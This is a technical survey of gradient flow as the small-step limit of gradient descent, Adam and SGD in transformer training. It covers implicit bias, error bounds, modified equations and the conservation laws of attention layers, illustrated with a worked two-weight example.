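# Gradient-flow limits of transformer training and the solutions that gradient descent reaches

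## Gradient descent and its small-step limit

Gradient flow is the differential equation that gradient descent becomes as its step size shrinks to zero. Many of the proofs about which weights a transformer ends up with are proofs for gradient flow. Actual training takes finite steps, so these results apply to it only to the extent that gradient descent and gradient flow reach the same weights.

Training begins with a loss. Write all of a network's weights as one long vector θ. The loss L(θ) is a single number that measures how badly the network with those weights does on its training examples. For a language model it is, roughly, how little probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. The gradient ∇L(θ) collects the derivatives of the loss with respect to every weight and points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent starts from some θ₀, usually random,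 and moves against the gradient again and again:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ)

The factor η is the step size, or learning rate. In this plain form, every step uses the whole training set. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that almost nobody trains a network this way. The methods people do use developed from it, but they estimate the gradient from small random batches of data and often rescale it.

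Now move θₖ to the left-hand side and divide by η. The result, (θₖ₊₁ − θₖ)/η = −∇L(θₖ), has the form of distance over time, provided each step counts as lasting η units of time. Letting η go to zero gives gradient flow:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

For a run of gradient descent, the flow time t is the step size times the number of steps, a convention that *On the Stability and Convergence of Flow Map Training* (2026) also follows. This puts runs with different step sizes on the same time scale. For example, a thousand steps of size 0.01 and ten thousand steps of size 0.001 both reach flow time 10.

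Gradient descent is exactly what results from solving the gradient flow equation with Euler's method, the simplest numerical method for differential equations. Euler's method computes the slope at the current point, follows it in a straight line for a time η, and repeats. *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (Elkabetz and Cohen, 2021) builds its analysis on this equivalence. Gradient descent follows a path of straight segments near the flow's smooth curve through the space of weights, and the gap between the two is the numerical error of Euler's method.

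Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, show that if the loss has a lower bound and its gradient is locally Lipschitz, meaning it does not change too abruptly, then exactly one gradient flow path leaves each starting point, and it continues for all time. Networks with smooth activation functions and the usual smooth losses meet these conditions. The starting weights therefore determine the whole path and, if the path converges, its endpoint. *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions* (Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues, 2023) calls this endpoint the gradient flow solution of those weights. With the logistic loss, common in classification, the weights can instead grow forever, with only their direction converging.

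Theorists like gradient flow mainly because it has no step size to track. The chain rule also gives dL/dt = −‖∇L‖² along the flow, so the loss never increases. Gradient descent does have a step size, and too large a step can overshoot and raise the loss. A drawback of the flow, as Elkabetz and Cohen note, is that it has no steps to count and so doesn't account for the amount of computation.

### Many weights, one function

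A transformer represents a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own vector. An attention layer moves information between these vectors through one or more attention heads, each with four weight matrices. The query weights W_Q turn the current token's vector x into a query. For each token the head can attend to, the key weights W_K turn its vector y into a key, and the value weights W_V turn y into a value. The inner product of query and key is the attention score, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one. The head averages the values using these shares, multiplies the average by the output weights W_O, and adds the result to x.

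The attention score is xᵀW_QᵀW_K y. The query and key weights therefore affect the head only through the key-query product W_QᵀW_K, and the value and output weights affect it only through W_O W_V. Doubling every query weight and halving every key weight leaves the network's output unchanged, so any weights that fit the training data belong to an infinite family that fits it equally well.

Some of the alternative solutions use different mechanisms. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that adds information about the preceding token to each token's vector, and the two heads together form an induction circuit. Other arrangements of heads can sometimes do the same job. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues,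 2026) studies small transformers on a task that several such circuits could solve. The random starting weights determined which circuit formed, with sharp boundaries between the starting weights that led to different circuits.

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others when many fit the data equally well. The simplest case is linear regression with more weights than data points. Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that gradient flow in this case converges to the perfect fit closest to the starting weights. Nonlinear models are much harder to analyze. Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025) ask in *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* how a network with far more weights than training examples can recover the function that produced the examples when many other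 functions also fit them. For transformers, the main questions are which weights training reaches from a random start and whether gradient flow predicts those weights correctly.

### Two weights, solved completely

Both can be seen in a model with two weights, u and v, whose output is the product uv and whose target is 1:

L(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)²

*The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) analyses this loss at length, and Kreisler and colleagues study the version with any number of factors. The variables u and v can be seen as scalar versions of the query and key weights, though a real attention layer passes their product through a softmax.

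Every point with uv = 1 has zero loss: (1, 1), (2, ½), (10, 0.1), and their negatives. These minima form a curve, a valley floor along which the model's output never changes. Write r = uv − 1 for the error. The derivatives of the loss are rv with respect to u and ru with respect to v, so the flow is

du/dt = −rv, dv/dt = −ru

A fixed point is a set of weights at which the gradient is zero, so gradient descent leaves them unchanged. Here the fixed points are the origin and the whole valley where r = 0. The loss at the origin is ½ and curves downward along u = v, so the origin is not a minimum. A fixed point with at least one such direction is called a strict saddle.

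Differentiating u² − v² along the flow gives 2u(−rv) − 2v(−ru) = 0, so u² − v² keeps its starting value. The same is true for any other target, and for any other smooth loss that depends on the weights only through uv, because these changes affect only r. A function of the weights that stays constant along the flow for any data is called a conserved quantity. Attention layers also have conserved quantities.

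Suppose training starts at (3, 0), where u² − v² = 9. The product uv starts at 0 and changes at the rate −r(u² + v²). Since u² + v² never drops below 9, the error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−9t), and at most about one per cent of it is left by flow time ½. The endpoint must therefore satisfy both uv = 1 and u² − v² = 9. Substituting v = 1/u gives u⁴ − 9u² − 1 = 0, so u² = (9 + √85)/2, and the flow ends near (3.02, 0.33). The equations also have a solution near (−3.02, −0.33), but the flow cannot reach it because u would have to pass through zero, and u² never falls below 9.

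The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and sharpness is its largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the most steeply curved direction. At a minimum of this loss, the Hessian has rows (v², 1) and (1, u²). Its eigenvalues are 0, for the direction along the valley floor, and u² + v², for the direction across it. At the endpoint, (u² − v²)² = 81 and uv = 1, so the identity (u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4(uv)² gives a sharpness of √85, about 9.2. The flattest minima are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with sharpness 2.

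The minima (3.02, 0.33) and (1, 1) have the same loss, and the flow reaches the first because of where it started. The conserved quantity makes this dependence exact. This implicit bias differs from that of linear regression, where the flow reaches the minimum closest to its start. Here the minimum closest to (3, 0) is about (3.04, 0.33), slightly different from the flow's endpoint. The result also depends on the initialisation scale, meaning the typical size of the random starting weights. Two small weights cannot have a large difference of squares, so small starts lead close to a balanced minimum. From (0.1, 0.05), for example, the flow ends near (1.002, 0.998), with a sharpness barely above 2. A large start may also lead to a balanced minimum, as from (3, 3) to (1, 1), but it need not.

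The hyperbola u² − v² = 9 is an example of an invariant manifold, a set of weights that a training trajectory never leaves once it starts there. The line u = v is another. On this line the two weights have equal derivatives, so they stay equal, and the problem reduces to a single equation for their common value s, ds/dt = −s(s² − 1). Zhao and colleagues give a comparable case in which two neurons that start as exact copies of each other receive the same gradient and remain copies whatever the data. A main reason for the interest in invariant manifolds is that such reductions let a few coordinates describe all the weights.

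A random start, however, will almost never lie exactly on the line u = v, so it matters whether an invariant manifold is also attractive, meaning that trajectories starting nearby approach it. This line is not attractive under the flow, because a trajectory with u² − v² = 0.1 keeps that imbalance throughout. Musat and colleagues prove only invariance for their transformers, and their evidence for attraction comes from experiments.

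The line u = −v is also invariant. From any start on it, the flow converges to the saddle at the origin, where the loss is ½. From every other start, it reaches a minimum. If u and v are drawn from a continuous distribution with no special structure (a generic initialisation), the probability of starting on that line is zero. The flow therefore reaches a minimum generically, meaning for all starts except a set of probability zero.

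When gradient descent with a finite step size η is close to a minimum, each step multiplies the remaining error in a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. If λ exceeds 2/η, that factor is below −1, so the error flips sign and grows. Gradient descent can therefore settle at (3.02, 0.33) only if η is below 2/√85, about 0.217. With a larger step, its oscillations can carry it to a flatter minimum instead. Cohen and colleagues found the same threshold in real networks. The sharpness, which is the largest curvature, rises during training until it reaches 2/η and then stays near that value while the loss falls unevenly, a regime they named the edge of stability. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) concludes that no smooth flow of the loss can approximate the optimisation path in that regime. In 2021, Elkabetz and Cohen called it an open question how much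 of the flow's answer carries over to gradient descent. The question is harder than the two-weight example suggests, because real networks have many curved directions at once.

### A different flow, and a different limit

Mathematicians who write about transformers also use the word "flow" for the motion of tokens through a network's layers. In *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) treat the tokens of a text as particles and the layers as moments in time. Each layer shifts each token's vector by an amount that depends on the other tokens, and when there are many layers and the shifts are small, a differential equation describes the motion. In *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers* (2025), time also stands for the position of a layer, and the attention weights are functions of that time. *Optimal and Diffusion Transports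 in Machine Learning* (2025) describes this as an infinite-depth limit.

The training-time flow, the subject here, describes how the weights change over a training run on given data, whereas the layer-depth flow describes how tokens move through a network with given weights during a single pass of a text. Geshkovski and colleagues study the layer-depth flow in a simplified model whose query, key and value matrices all equal the identity. They prove that the tokens drift together into clusters and, in the long run, into a single point. This result concerns what a stack of layers does to its input and does not cover how the weights were obtained. The two flows are easy to confuse because one variant of their model is itself a gradient flow (a "Wasserstein" gradient flow, on distributions of tokens). That flow decreases an energy that depends on the tokens' positions, not the training loss.

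Infinite width is a separate limit, which can be taken with or without shrinking the step size. The number of neurons in each layer grows without bound, or in a transformer, as Geshkovski and colleagues suggest, the number of heads. Under a particular scaling of the weights, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) parameterisation, the Hessian of an infinitely wide network barely changes during training, so its sharpness stays close to its initial value. The small-step limit alone does not keep sharpness constant. When Cohen and colleagues ran gradient flow on a VGG, an image-recognition network of finite width, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2227.6.

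## Theorems on how long the flow stays close to gradient descent

Each step of gradient descent adds a small Euler error. Whether these errors matter by the end of training depends on how they accumulate, which standard results in numerical analysis describe.

### The error of Euler's method

Take one step from θ. Gradient descent arrives at θ − η∇L(θ). The flow starts with the same velocity, −∇L, but its velocity changes on the way. By the chain rule the gradient changes at the rate H dθ/dt, where H is the Hessian, so the flow's acceleration is −H(−∇L) = H∇L. After time η the flow has reached

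θ(η) = θ − η∇L(θ) + (η²/2)H∇L(θ) + terms of order η³

The gap after one step is therefore about (η²/2)H∇L. Let M be the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian H, and G the largest gradient norm, in a region that contains both paths. One step then adds an error of at most η²MG/2.

Reaching flow time t takes t/η steps. If the errors merely added up, their total would be at most ηtMG/2. But an early error also changes every later gradient. Two points a distance e apart have gradients that differ by at most Me, so a single step can leave the points up to (1 + ηM)e apart. The gap eₖ after k steps therefore obeys

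eₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 + ηM)eₖ + η²MG/2

and summing over the steps gives

gap at flow time t ≤ (ηG/2)(e^(Mt) − 1)

For any fixed t, halving the step size halves this bound, so gradient descent converges to the flow as η shrinks. The difficulty is that the bound grows exponentially with M times the length of the run, though only linearly with G, which measures how fast the weights move.

The bound can be far larger than the true gap between gradient descent and the flow. For example, with the two-weight loss ½(uv − 1)² and the start (3, 0), M is about 9.2 and G is 3. With η = 0.001, the bound at flow time 1 is about 15, while the true gap is below 0.0001. At flow time 5, the bound is about 10¹⁷.

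The bound is so loose because it treats all curvature as if it pushed paths apart. In a direction where the loss has positive curvature λ, the flow shrinks the distance between neighbouring paths by a factor of e^(−λt) over time t. The curvature of 9.2 in the example is positive, so it shrinks errors. The bound also assumes that the gradient stays at its largest value, but near a minimum the gradient goes to zero, and so does the new error added at each step.

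### Only negative curvature amplifies the error

Elkabetz and Cohen replace M in the exponent with a quantity that keeps track of sign. Let c(t) be minus the smallest Hessian eigenvalue near the flow's position at time t. It is positive only where the loss curves downward in some direction. If both paths start at the same point, their theorem amounts to

gap at flow time t ≤ ηMG ∫₀ᵗ exp(∫ₛᵗ c(r) dr) ds

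provided that the right-hand side is no larger than the neighbourhood in which M, G and c were measured. M and G now appear only as factors. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount, a single step size keeps gradient descent close to the flow forever. If the loss is merely convex, the permitted step shrinks like 1/t. If c stays positive, the permitted step shrinks exponentially with t, and Elkabetz and Cohen give an example in which this really happens.

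In the two-weight example, the smallest eigenvalue on the flow's path starts at about −0.11 and turns positive once uv passes 1/3, at a flow time of about 0.05. At flow time 1, the refined bound is roughly 0.03, compared with 15 for the earlier bound. That is still hundreds of times the true gap, but small enough to be useful.

Neural network losses are not convex, and with three or more layers the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian has no lower limit. Enlarging some layers and shrinking others can make the downward curvature arbitrarily strong without changing the network's function. A flow that starts near zero avoids this because it keeps the sizes of the layers balanced. Elkabetz and Cohen use this balance to show that the smallest eigenvalue along such a flow is only moderately negative, and that it approaches zero or above as the network comes to fit its data. Their proof covers fully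 connected and convolutional networks with homogeneous activations, for which multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Softmax lacks this property, so the result does not directly apply to transformers.

A deep linear network is a product of weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them. For such networks with a single output, preprocessed inputs and balanced random starting weights, they prove that gradient descent with a small enough step brings the loss as close as desired to its minimum, with probability one. The proof follows the flow until its loss is nearly minimal, then uses the bound above to show that gradient descent stays close to the flow for that long. The step size it permits is below 10⁻²⁰ for three layers, even from the most favourable start.

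They trained small networks on images of handwritten digits with a step of 0.001, then repeated each run with the step divided by 2, 5, 10 and 20. Loss and weights at equal flow times differed only slightly. So the theorem's condition is sufficient but far from necessary, at least for small networks and at a step size that allows curvatures up to 2000.

### A flow that follows gradient descent more closely

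One can also look for a different differential equation that gradient descent follows more closely, instead of bounding the gap. Numerical analysts call this backward error analysis, and *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) applied it to training neural networks.

Add an unknown correction f to the flow:

dθ/dt = −∇L + ηf

After time η, the solution has reached θ − η∇L + η²f + (η²/2)H∇L, up to terms of order η³. For this to match the gradient descent step θ − η∇L, the two terms in η² must cancel, so f = −½H∇L. Since the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, this is the same as f = −¼∇‖∇L‖². The corrected equation is then itself a gradient flow,

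dθ/dt = −∇(L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²)

The error of one step falls from order η² to order η³, and the gap over a fixed flow time falls from order η to order η². To this accuracy, gradient descent on L behaves like gradient flow on L plus a penalty on large gradients. The penalty is not explicitly part of the training loss, and Barrett and Dherin call its effect implicit gradient regularisation.

The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so the modified loss has the same global minima as L. But the weights take a different route and so reach a different point in a valley of equally good solutions. For the two-weight loss, ‖∇L‖² equals 2L(u² + v²), so the modified loss is L(1 + (η/2)(u² + v²)), which penalizes large weights. Along the modified flow, u² − v² decays at the rate ηr², where r is the error uv − 1, instead of staying constant. This matches gradient descent, where each step multiplies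 u² − v² by exactly 1 − η²r². From (3, 0) with η = 0.1, u² − v² falls from 9 to 8.91, and the final sharpness is 9.13, compared with 9.22 for the unmodified flow. Barrett and Dherin ran the same kind of model and found that larger steps led to minima with smaller weights.

From this they predict that larger steps lead to flatter minima and, because flat minima often go with good performance on new data, to higher test accuracy. Their experiments on image classifiers support these predictions. Test accuracy also rose when they added the penalty explicitly, which separates its effect from the other effects of a large step. The link to flatness is not a theorem, however, and they point out that some losses have minima that are all equally flat.

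The correction also cannot explain every benefit of large steps. Local minima of L remain local minima of the modified loss, so a run that follows the flow of either loss cannot leave one. Mohtashami, Jaggi and Stich (2022), in *Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, construct losses with a sharp local minimum and a flatter global one. From a random start, gradient descent with a suitably large step reaches the global minimum with probability one, but with a small step it has a positive chance of ending in the local minimum. The large step exceeds 2 divided by the curvature of the sharp minimum, so the iterates bounce out of it.

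### Why the expansion fails near the threshold

The example of a single weight x with loss L = ½λx² shows the limits of the method. Each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. Over the same time η, the flow of L multiplies x by e^(−ηλ), and the flow of the modified loss multiplies it by e^(−ηλ − (ηλ)²/2).

| ηλ | Gradient descent | Flow of L | Flow of the modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
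| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.535 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.223 |
| 1.5 | −0.500 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| 1.9 | −0.900 | 0.150 | 0.025 |
| 2.1 | −1.100 | 0.122 | 0.014 |

With a = ηλ, the exponent of the modified flow is the first two terms of the series log(1 − a) = −a − a²/2 − a³/3 − …. Further corrections add more terms, but the series converges only for a below 1. For a above 1, gradient descent jumps over the minimum at every step. No flow on a line can do this, because it would have to pass through the fixed point at x = 0. As a approaches 2, gradient descent converges more slowly while the modified flow converges faster, and the correction makes the prediction worse than the plain flow's.

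Barrett and Dherin suggest that the limited range of step sizes where their expansion holds overlaps substantially with the step sizes in common use. The edge of stability is evidence against this, because η times the sharpness stays near 2 there. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) concludes that modified equations of this kind do not extend to the oscillatory regime, and develops models that represent the oscillation explicitly.

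### Momentum and weight decay

Practical optimisers have small-step limits of their own. Heavy-ball momentum adds a fraction β of the previous move to each gradient step:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ) + β(θₖ − θₖ₋₁)

If the momentum parameter β stays fixed while η goes to zero, the limit is dθ/dt = −∇L/(1 − β). This is gradient flow sped up by a factor of 1/(1 − β), so it follows the same path to the same endpoint. But a formula quoted in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida, 2023) implies that the correction to this flow, a gradient penalty, is (1 + β)/(1 − β) times as strong as for plain gradient descent moving at the same speed. For the usual β = 0.9 the ratio is 19, so with momentum the step must be correspondingly smaller for the flow to be accurate.

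To keep the inertia visible, one can write the flow at the actual value of β. Let m be a running average of past gradients and let gradient descent move along m. Measured in steps, the equations are

dθ/dt = −η[βm + (1 − β)∇L(θ)], dm/dt = (1 − β)[∇L(θ) − m]

so m trails the gradient by about 1/(1 − β) steps. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) calls equations of this type stable flows and lists them for eight optimisers. For Nesterov's variant of momentum, the gradient is the one at the look-ahead point θ − ηβm.

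Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With plain gradient descent, it adds −ζθ to the flow, where ζ is the decay rate, giving the gradient flow of L + (ζ/2)‖θ‖². Even a small ζ eventually determines where along the valley the run ends. In the two-weight model, u² − v² now decays like e^(−2ζt). A run from (3, 0) first falls to the valley near (3.02, 0.33), then moves slowly along it until the two weights are equal and their product is 1 − ζ. With ζ = 0.01, this slow movement takes a flow time in the hundreds and continues long after the loss has flattened.

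### The two small-step limits of Adam

Adam is a standard optimiser for transformers. It keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, s ← β₂s + (1 − β₂)g²

Adam then rescales m and s to correct for their start at zero, and moves the weight by −ηm/(√s + ε). The constant ε prevents division by zero. Common settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. RMSProp, an older method, uses s but not m.

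What happens as η goes to zero depends on what happens to β₁ and β₂, as Ma, Wu and E (2020), in *A Qualitative Study of the Dynamic Behavior for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, showed. Suppose the two factors stay fixed. The averages then cover a fixed number of steps, which takes up less and less flow time, so m tends to the current gradient and √s to its absolute value. For each weight separately, the limit is

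dθ/dt = −∇L/(|∇L| + ε)

which is close to −sign(∇L). In this sign flow every weight moves at nearly the same speed, however large or small its gradient.

Suppose instead that the factors approach 1 in proportion to the step, with 1 − β₁ = bη and 1 − β₂ = aη. The averages then keep a memory of fixed length in flow time, and the limit is the Adam flow:

dm/dt = b(∇L − m), ds/dt = a((∇L)² − s), dθ/dt = −m̂/(√ŝ + ε)

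where m̂ = m/(1 − e^(−bt)) and ŝ = s/(1 − e^(−at)). Ma and colleagues prove convergence to each limit over any finite flow time. With η = 0.001 and β₂ = 0.999, the memory of s lasts about a thousand steps, or one unit of flow time. The sign flow is a fair model of such a run only if the gradient changes little over that period.

Neither limit is gradient flow, and either can end at a different solution from gradient flow's. On the two-weight loss, starting from (3, 0) with ε negligible, the sign flow increases both u and v at speed 1, so u − v stays at 3 while uv rises to 1. It ends at about (3.30, 0.30), where the sharpness is 11, compared with 9.2 at gradient flow's endpoint. Both endpoints fit the data perfectly. A proof that gradient flow reaches a particular solution therefore does not by itself apply to a model trained with Adam, however small the step.

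In some settings the endpoints do agree. With the logistic loss, once the network classifies its data perfectly, its weights keep growing and the gradients shrink toward zero. Eventually √s falls far below ε, so the denominator is nearly the same for every weight and the flow follows the gradient's direction. *The Implicit Bias for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2020) uses a change of variables to turn the flows of RMSProp and of Adam without momentum into a rescaled gradient flow. Cattaneo and colleagues cite a proof that both methods maximise the margin of homogeneous networks, which is how clearly the network classifies its hardest example relative to the size of its weights. The argument depends on gradients falling below ε, which is 10⁻⁸ by default, and many real runs stop long before that.

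Ma and colleagues show that if the squared length of the gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the excess loss, the sign flow reaches a minimum in finite time, while gradient flow only approaches its minimum. Adam with a fixed step, however, oscillates near the minimum instead of settling there, unless the loss is extremely flat at that point, as cross-entropy can be. This happens because √s vanishes close to a minimum, so the effective step grows to η/ε, and stability requires η to be below 2ε divided by the sharpness.

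Backward error analysis gives another contrast. For Adam with β₂ greater than β₁, as in the common settings, Cattaneo and colleagues find that the first correction usually rewards a large gradient where that of gradient descent penalises one. The modified loss, to first order, is

L + (η/2)[(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) − (1 + β₂)/(1 − β₂)]‖∇L‖₁

where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The bracket is 19 − 1999 = −1980. In their full-batch experiments on small images, with vision transformers among the models, a stronger predicted effect went together with worse test performance. The size of the coefficient is also a warning. At η = 0.001 it is about −1, so the "correction" may be as large as the term that it corrects.

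AdamW subtracts weight decay directly from the weights instead of passing it through Adam's averages. In flow time this adds −ζθ outside the fraction, as in the equations of Regis and Chewi. The resulting flow is not a gradient flow of the penalised loss. In the sign flow, for example, the gradient can push a weight at a speed of at most 1, so no weight can come to rest at an absolute value above 1/ζ.

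### Limits that keep the noise

The gradient that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes from a random minibatch is ∇L plus noise with some covariance Σ. By flow time t there have been t/η steps, each adding a random displacement with covariance η²Σ, which makes ηtΣ in total. That goes to zero with η, so the strict small-step limit of SGD is still gradient flow. To keep the noise, theorists use a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

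dθ = −∇L(θ)dt + √η Σ^(1/2) dW

Here dW stands for the increments of Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. The step size η remains in the equation, so the SDE is an approximation for small η, not a limit. Under conditions on the smoothness of the loss and the tails of the noise, averages over many runs agree with averages over solutions of the SDE to within a constant times η, up to any fixed flow time. This result compares distributions, so an individual run need not stay near an individual solution. Since Σ is inversely proportional to the batch size, multiplying the batch size and the step size by the same number leaves the equation unchanged.

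Adam needs a different scaling, and *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a linear loss. Suppose the gradient is a constant g plus noise whose standard deviation σ is much larger than g. Adam's denominator √s is then about σ, so each step moves a weight by η/σ times the noisy gradient. After k steps the average movement is kηg/σ and its variance is kη². For both to stay fixed as η shrinks, k must grow like 1/η² and σ like 1/η. One step therefore counts as η² units of time instead of η, and 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ must also shrink like η². The paper also shows that no SDE approximation exists if the noise is much smaller than the gradient.

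Because σ is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, the batch would have to shrink in proportion to η², and it cannot shrink below one example. Malladi and colleagues avoid this limit with a simulation that combines two minibatch gradients to increase the noise, then takes more and smaller steps. On an image classifier, the simulated runs closely matched ordinary Adam. Their equation also gives a practical scaling rule. When the batch size is multiplied by four, the step size doubles, 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ are multiplied by four, and ε is halved. They tested the rule on language models and other models. For the language models, small-batch and large-batch runs differed by at most 0.5 in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

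In this SDE, s tracks the variance of the noise and not the square of the gradient. Adam then divides each weight's gradient by how noisy it is, which is nothing like the sign flow. Callisti, Romito and Triggiano (2025), in *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD*, show that there is a whole family of limits between batches that shrink like η² and batches of fixed size. At the fixed-size end, with β₁ and β₂ approaching 1 in proportion to η, the limit has no randomness, yet the noise leaves its mark:

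ds/dt = a((∇L)² + noise variance − s)

If the noise were equally strong in both weights of the two-weight model and much larger than the gradient, Adam would follow almost the same path as gradient flow and end near (3.02, 0.33). Without noise, Adam can end near (3.30, 0.30), as the sign flow does. So the endpoint of Adam can depend on the batch size even when the path is deterministic.

A more accurate version of these equations contains a second, independent source of noise, because the squared gradients also fluctuate. Callisti and colleagues' general proof for RMSProp requires an invertible noise covariance, and they acknowledge that this condition fails for networks with more weights than data. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) cautions against basing rules for changing the batch size on an SDE alone. One such rule for RMSProp leaves the differential equation unchanged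 but changes the solution, because it alters the starting value of the running average.

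## Theorems on what the flow preserves for any data

In the two-weight model, the conserved quantity u² − v² determines which minimum the flow reaches. Attention layers have conserved quantities of the same form, with matrices in place of numbers.

### The conserved matrices of attention

Let Q and K be the transposes of the query weights W_Q and the key weights W_K. Each has one row per coordinate of a token's vector and one column per dimension of the head. The key-query product is then QKᵀ, and the loss depends on Q and K only through it. Let G be the matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of QKᵀ. By the chain rule, the flow is

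dQ/dt = −GK, dK/dt = −GᵀQ

and therefore

d(QᵀQ)/dt = −KᵀGᵀQ − QᵀGK

d(KᵀK)/dt = −QᵀGK − KᵀGᵀQ

The right-hand sides are equal for every G, so QᵀQ − KᵀK stays constant. The value and output weights also affect the loss only through their product, so VᵀV − OᵀO is constant too, where V = W_Vᵀ and O = W_O.

Each diagonal entry of QᵀQ − KᵀK is the squared length of a column of Q minus the squared length of the same column of K, which is the analogue of u² − v². Each off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two columns of Q minus the inner product of the same two columns of K. For a head of dimension 64, the symmetric matrix QᵀQ − KᵀK has 64 × 65/2 = 2,080 independent entries, so each head has 4,160 conserved numbers.

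The derivation uses nothing about the data, the loss or the rest of the network, so the laws hold in a transformer of any depth, with or without normalisation layers, as long as the weights enter only through these products. Nguyen and Montúfar prove more generally that a network inherits all the conservation laws of one of its parts if it depends on that part's weights only through the function the part computes. This inheritance principle also covers low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a model by adding a product AB of two small matrices to a frozen weight matrix. In LoRA, AᵀA − BBᵀ stays constant.

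### Which lists of laws are complete

Along the flow, a function h of the weights changes at the rate −∇h · ∇L. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2023) showed that h is therefore a conservation law exactly when its gradient is perpendicular to the loss gradient for every possible data set. A list of conservation laws is complete if, near any typical point, every other law is a function of those on the list.

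A law that holds for any data must stay constant even if the data set changes during training. Following one flow for a moment, then another, then undoing each in turn usually leaves the weights slightly displaced in a new direction, much as a driver combines turning and rolling to move a car sideways into a parking space. Mathematicians call this displacement the Lie bracket. A law must also stay constant along these new directions, so the number of independent laws is the number of weights minus the number of independent directions reachable by combining flows. Marcotte and colleagues used this count to prove that the known laws for a product of two weight matrices are complete. They proved the same for two-layer networks with the ReLU activation, which sets negative inputs to zero. These networks have only one law per hidden neuron.

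Two years later, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, proved that the list of laws is complete for a single attention head and left the multi-head case open. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures*, derived the equations that any multi-head law must satisfy and concluded that the list is complete there too. Nguyen and Montúfar object that this proof does not show that every solution of those equations is a function of the known laws. Their proof starts from the fact that, when all heads have different key-query products, the function that the layer computes determines QKᵀ and VOᵀ for each head. The layer's only laws are then those of the individual products, which the 2023 result lists. Random starting weights satisfy the conditions generically. The proof also covers grouped-query attention, in which several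 heads share one set of key and value weights to save memory.

| Layer | What stays constant | Proof that the list is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, one head | QᵀQ − KᵀK and VᵀV − OᵀO | Marcotte and colleagues, 2025 |
| Attention, several heads | The same two matrices for each head | Nguyen and Montúfar |
| Grouped-query attention | For each group, the sum of QᵢᵀQᵢ over its heads minus KᵀK, and VᵀV minus the sum of OᵢᵀOᵢ | Nguyen and Montúfar |
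| Attention with rotary encodings | For each pair of columns, ‖Q‖² − ‖K‖²; for each head, VᵀV − OᵀO | Tran and colleagues |
| Feed-forward layer, SwiGLU | One difference of squared lengths per hidden unit | Tran and colleagues |
| Feed-forward layer, GELU or SiLU | Nothing | Tran and colleagues |
| Softmax classification layer | For each input coordinate, the sum of its weights over all classes | Marcotte and colleagues, 2025 |

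Rotary encodings, which many current language models use, remove most of the attention laws. They rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. The attention score then depends on QRKᵀ, with a different rotation R for each distance between tokens, and only a few changes of Q and K leave all these products unchanged. A head of dimension 64 has 32 laws for its query and key weights, compared with the 2,080 it would have without rotary encodings.

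The feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, differ for a similar reason. In a GELU or SiLU layer, doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it changes the output, because scaling the input to these activations does not scale their output by the same factor. A SwiGLU layer multiplies a SiLU unit by a linear unit. Scaling up the linear unit's weights and scaling down the output weights by the same factor leaves the layer's output unchanged, which gives one law. The classification layer has a law because adding the same number to every class score does not change the softmax probabilities. The softmax gate that distributes tokens among the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model has the same kind of law.

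For a whole transformer, it remains open whether the known laws are complete. Marcotte and colleagues showed in 2025 that skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, do not change the laws, because the added input does not depend on the layer's weights. They also showed that in deep transformers with single-head attention and no normalisation layers, the laws involving only one block's weights are exactly that block's own laws. Other laws could still combine weights from several blocks. A numerical search in a two-block residual network found no such law when the input had more than one dimension. With a one-dimensional input, they constructed a two-block example in which four weights have three laws in one region, only two of which come from the individual blocks.

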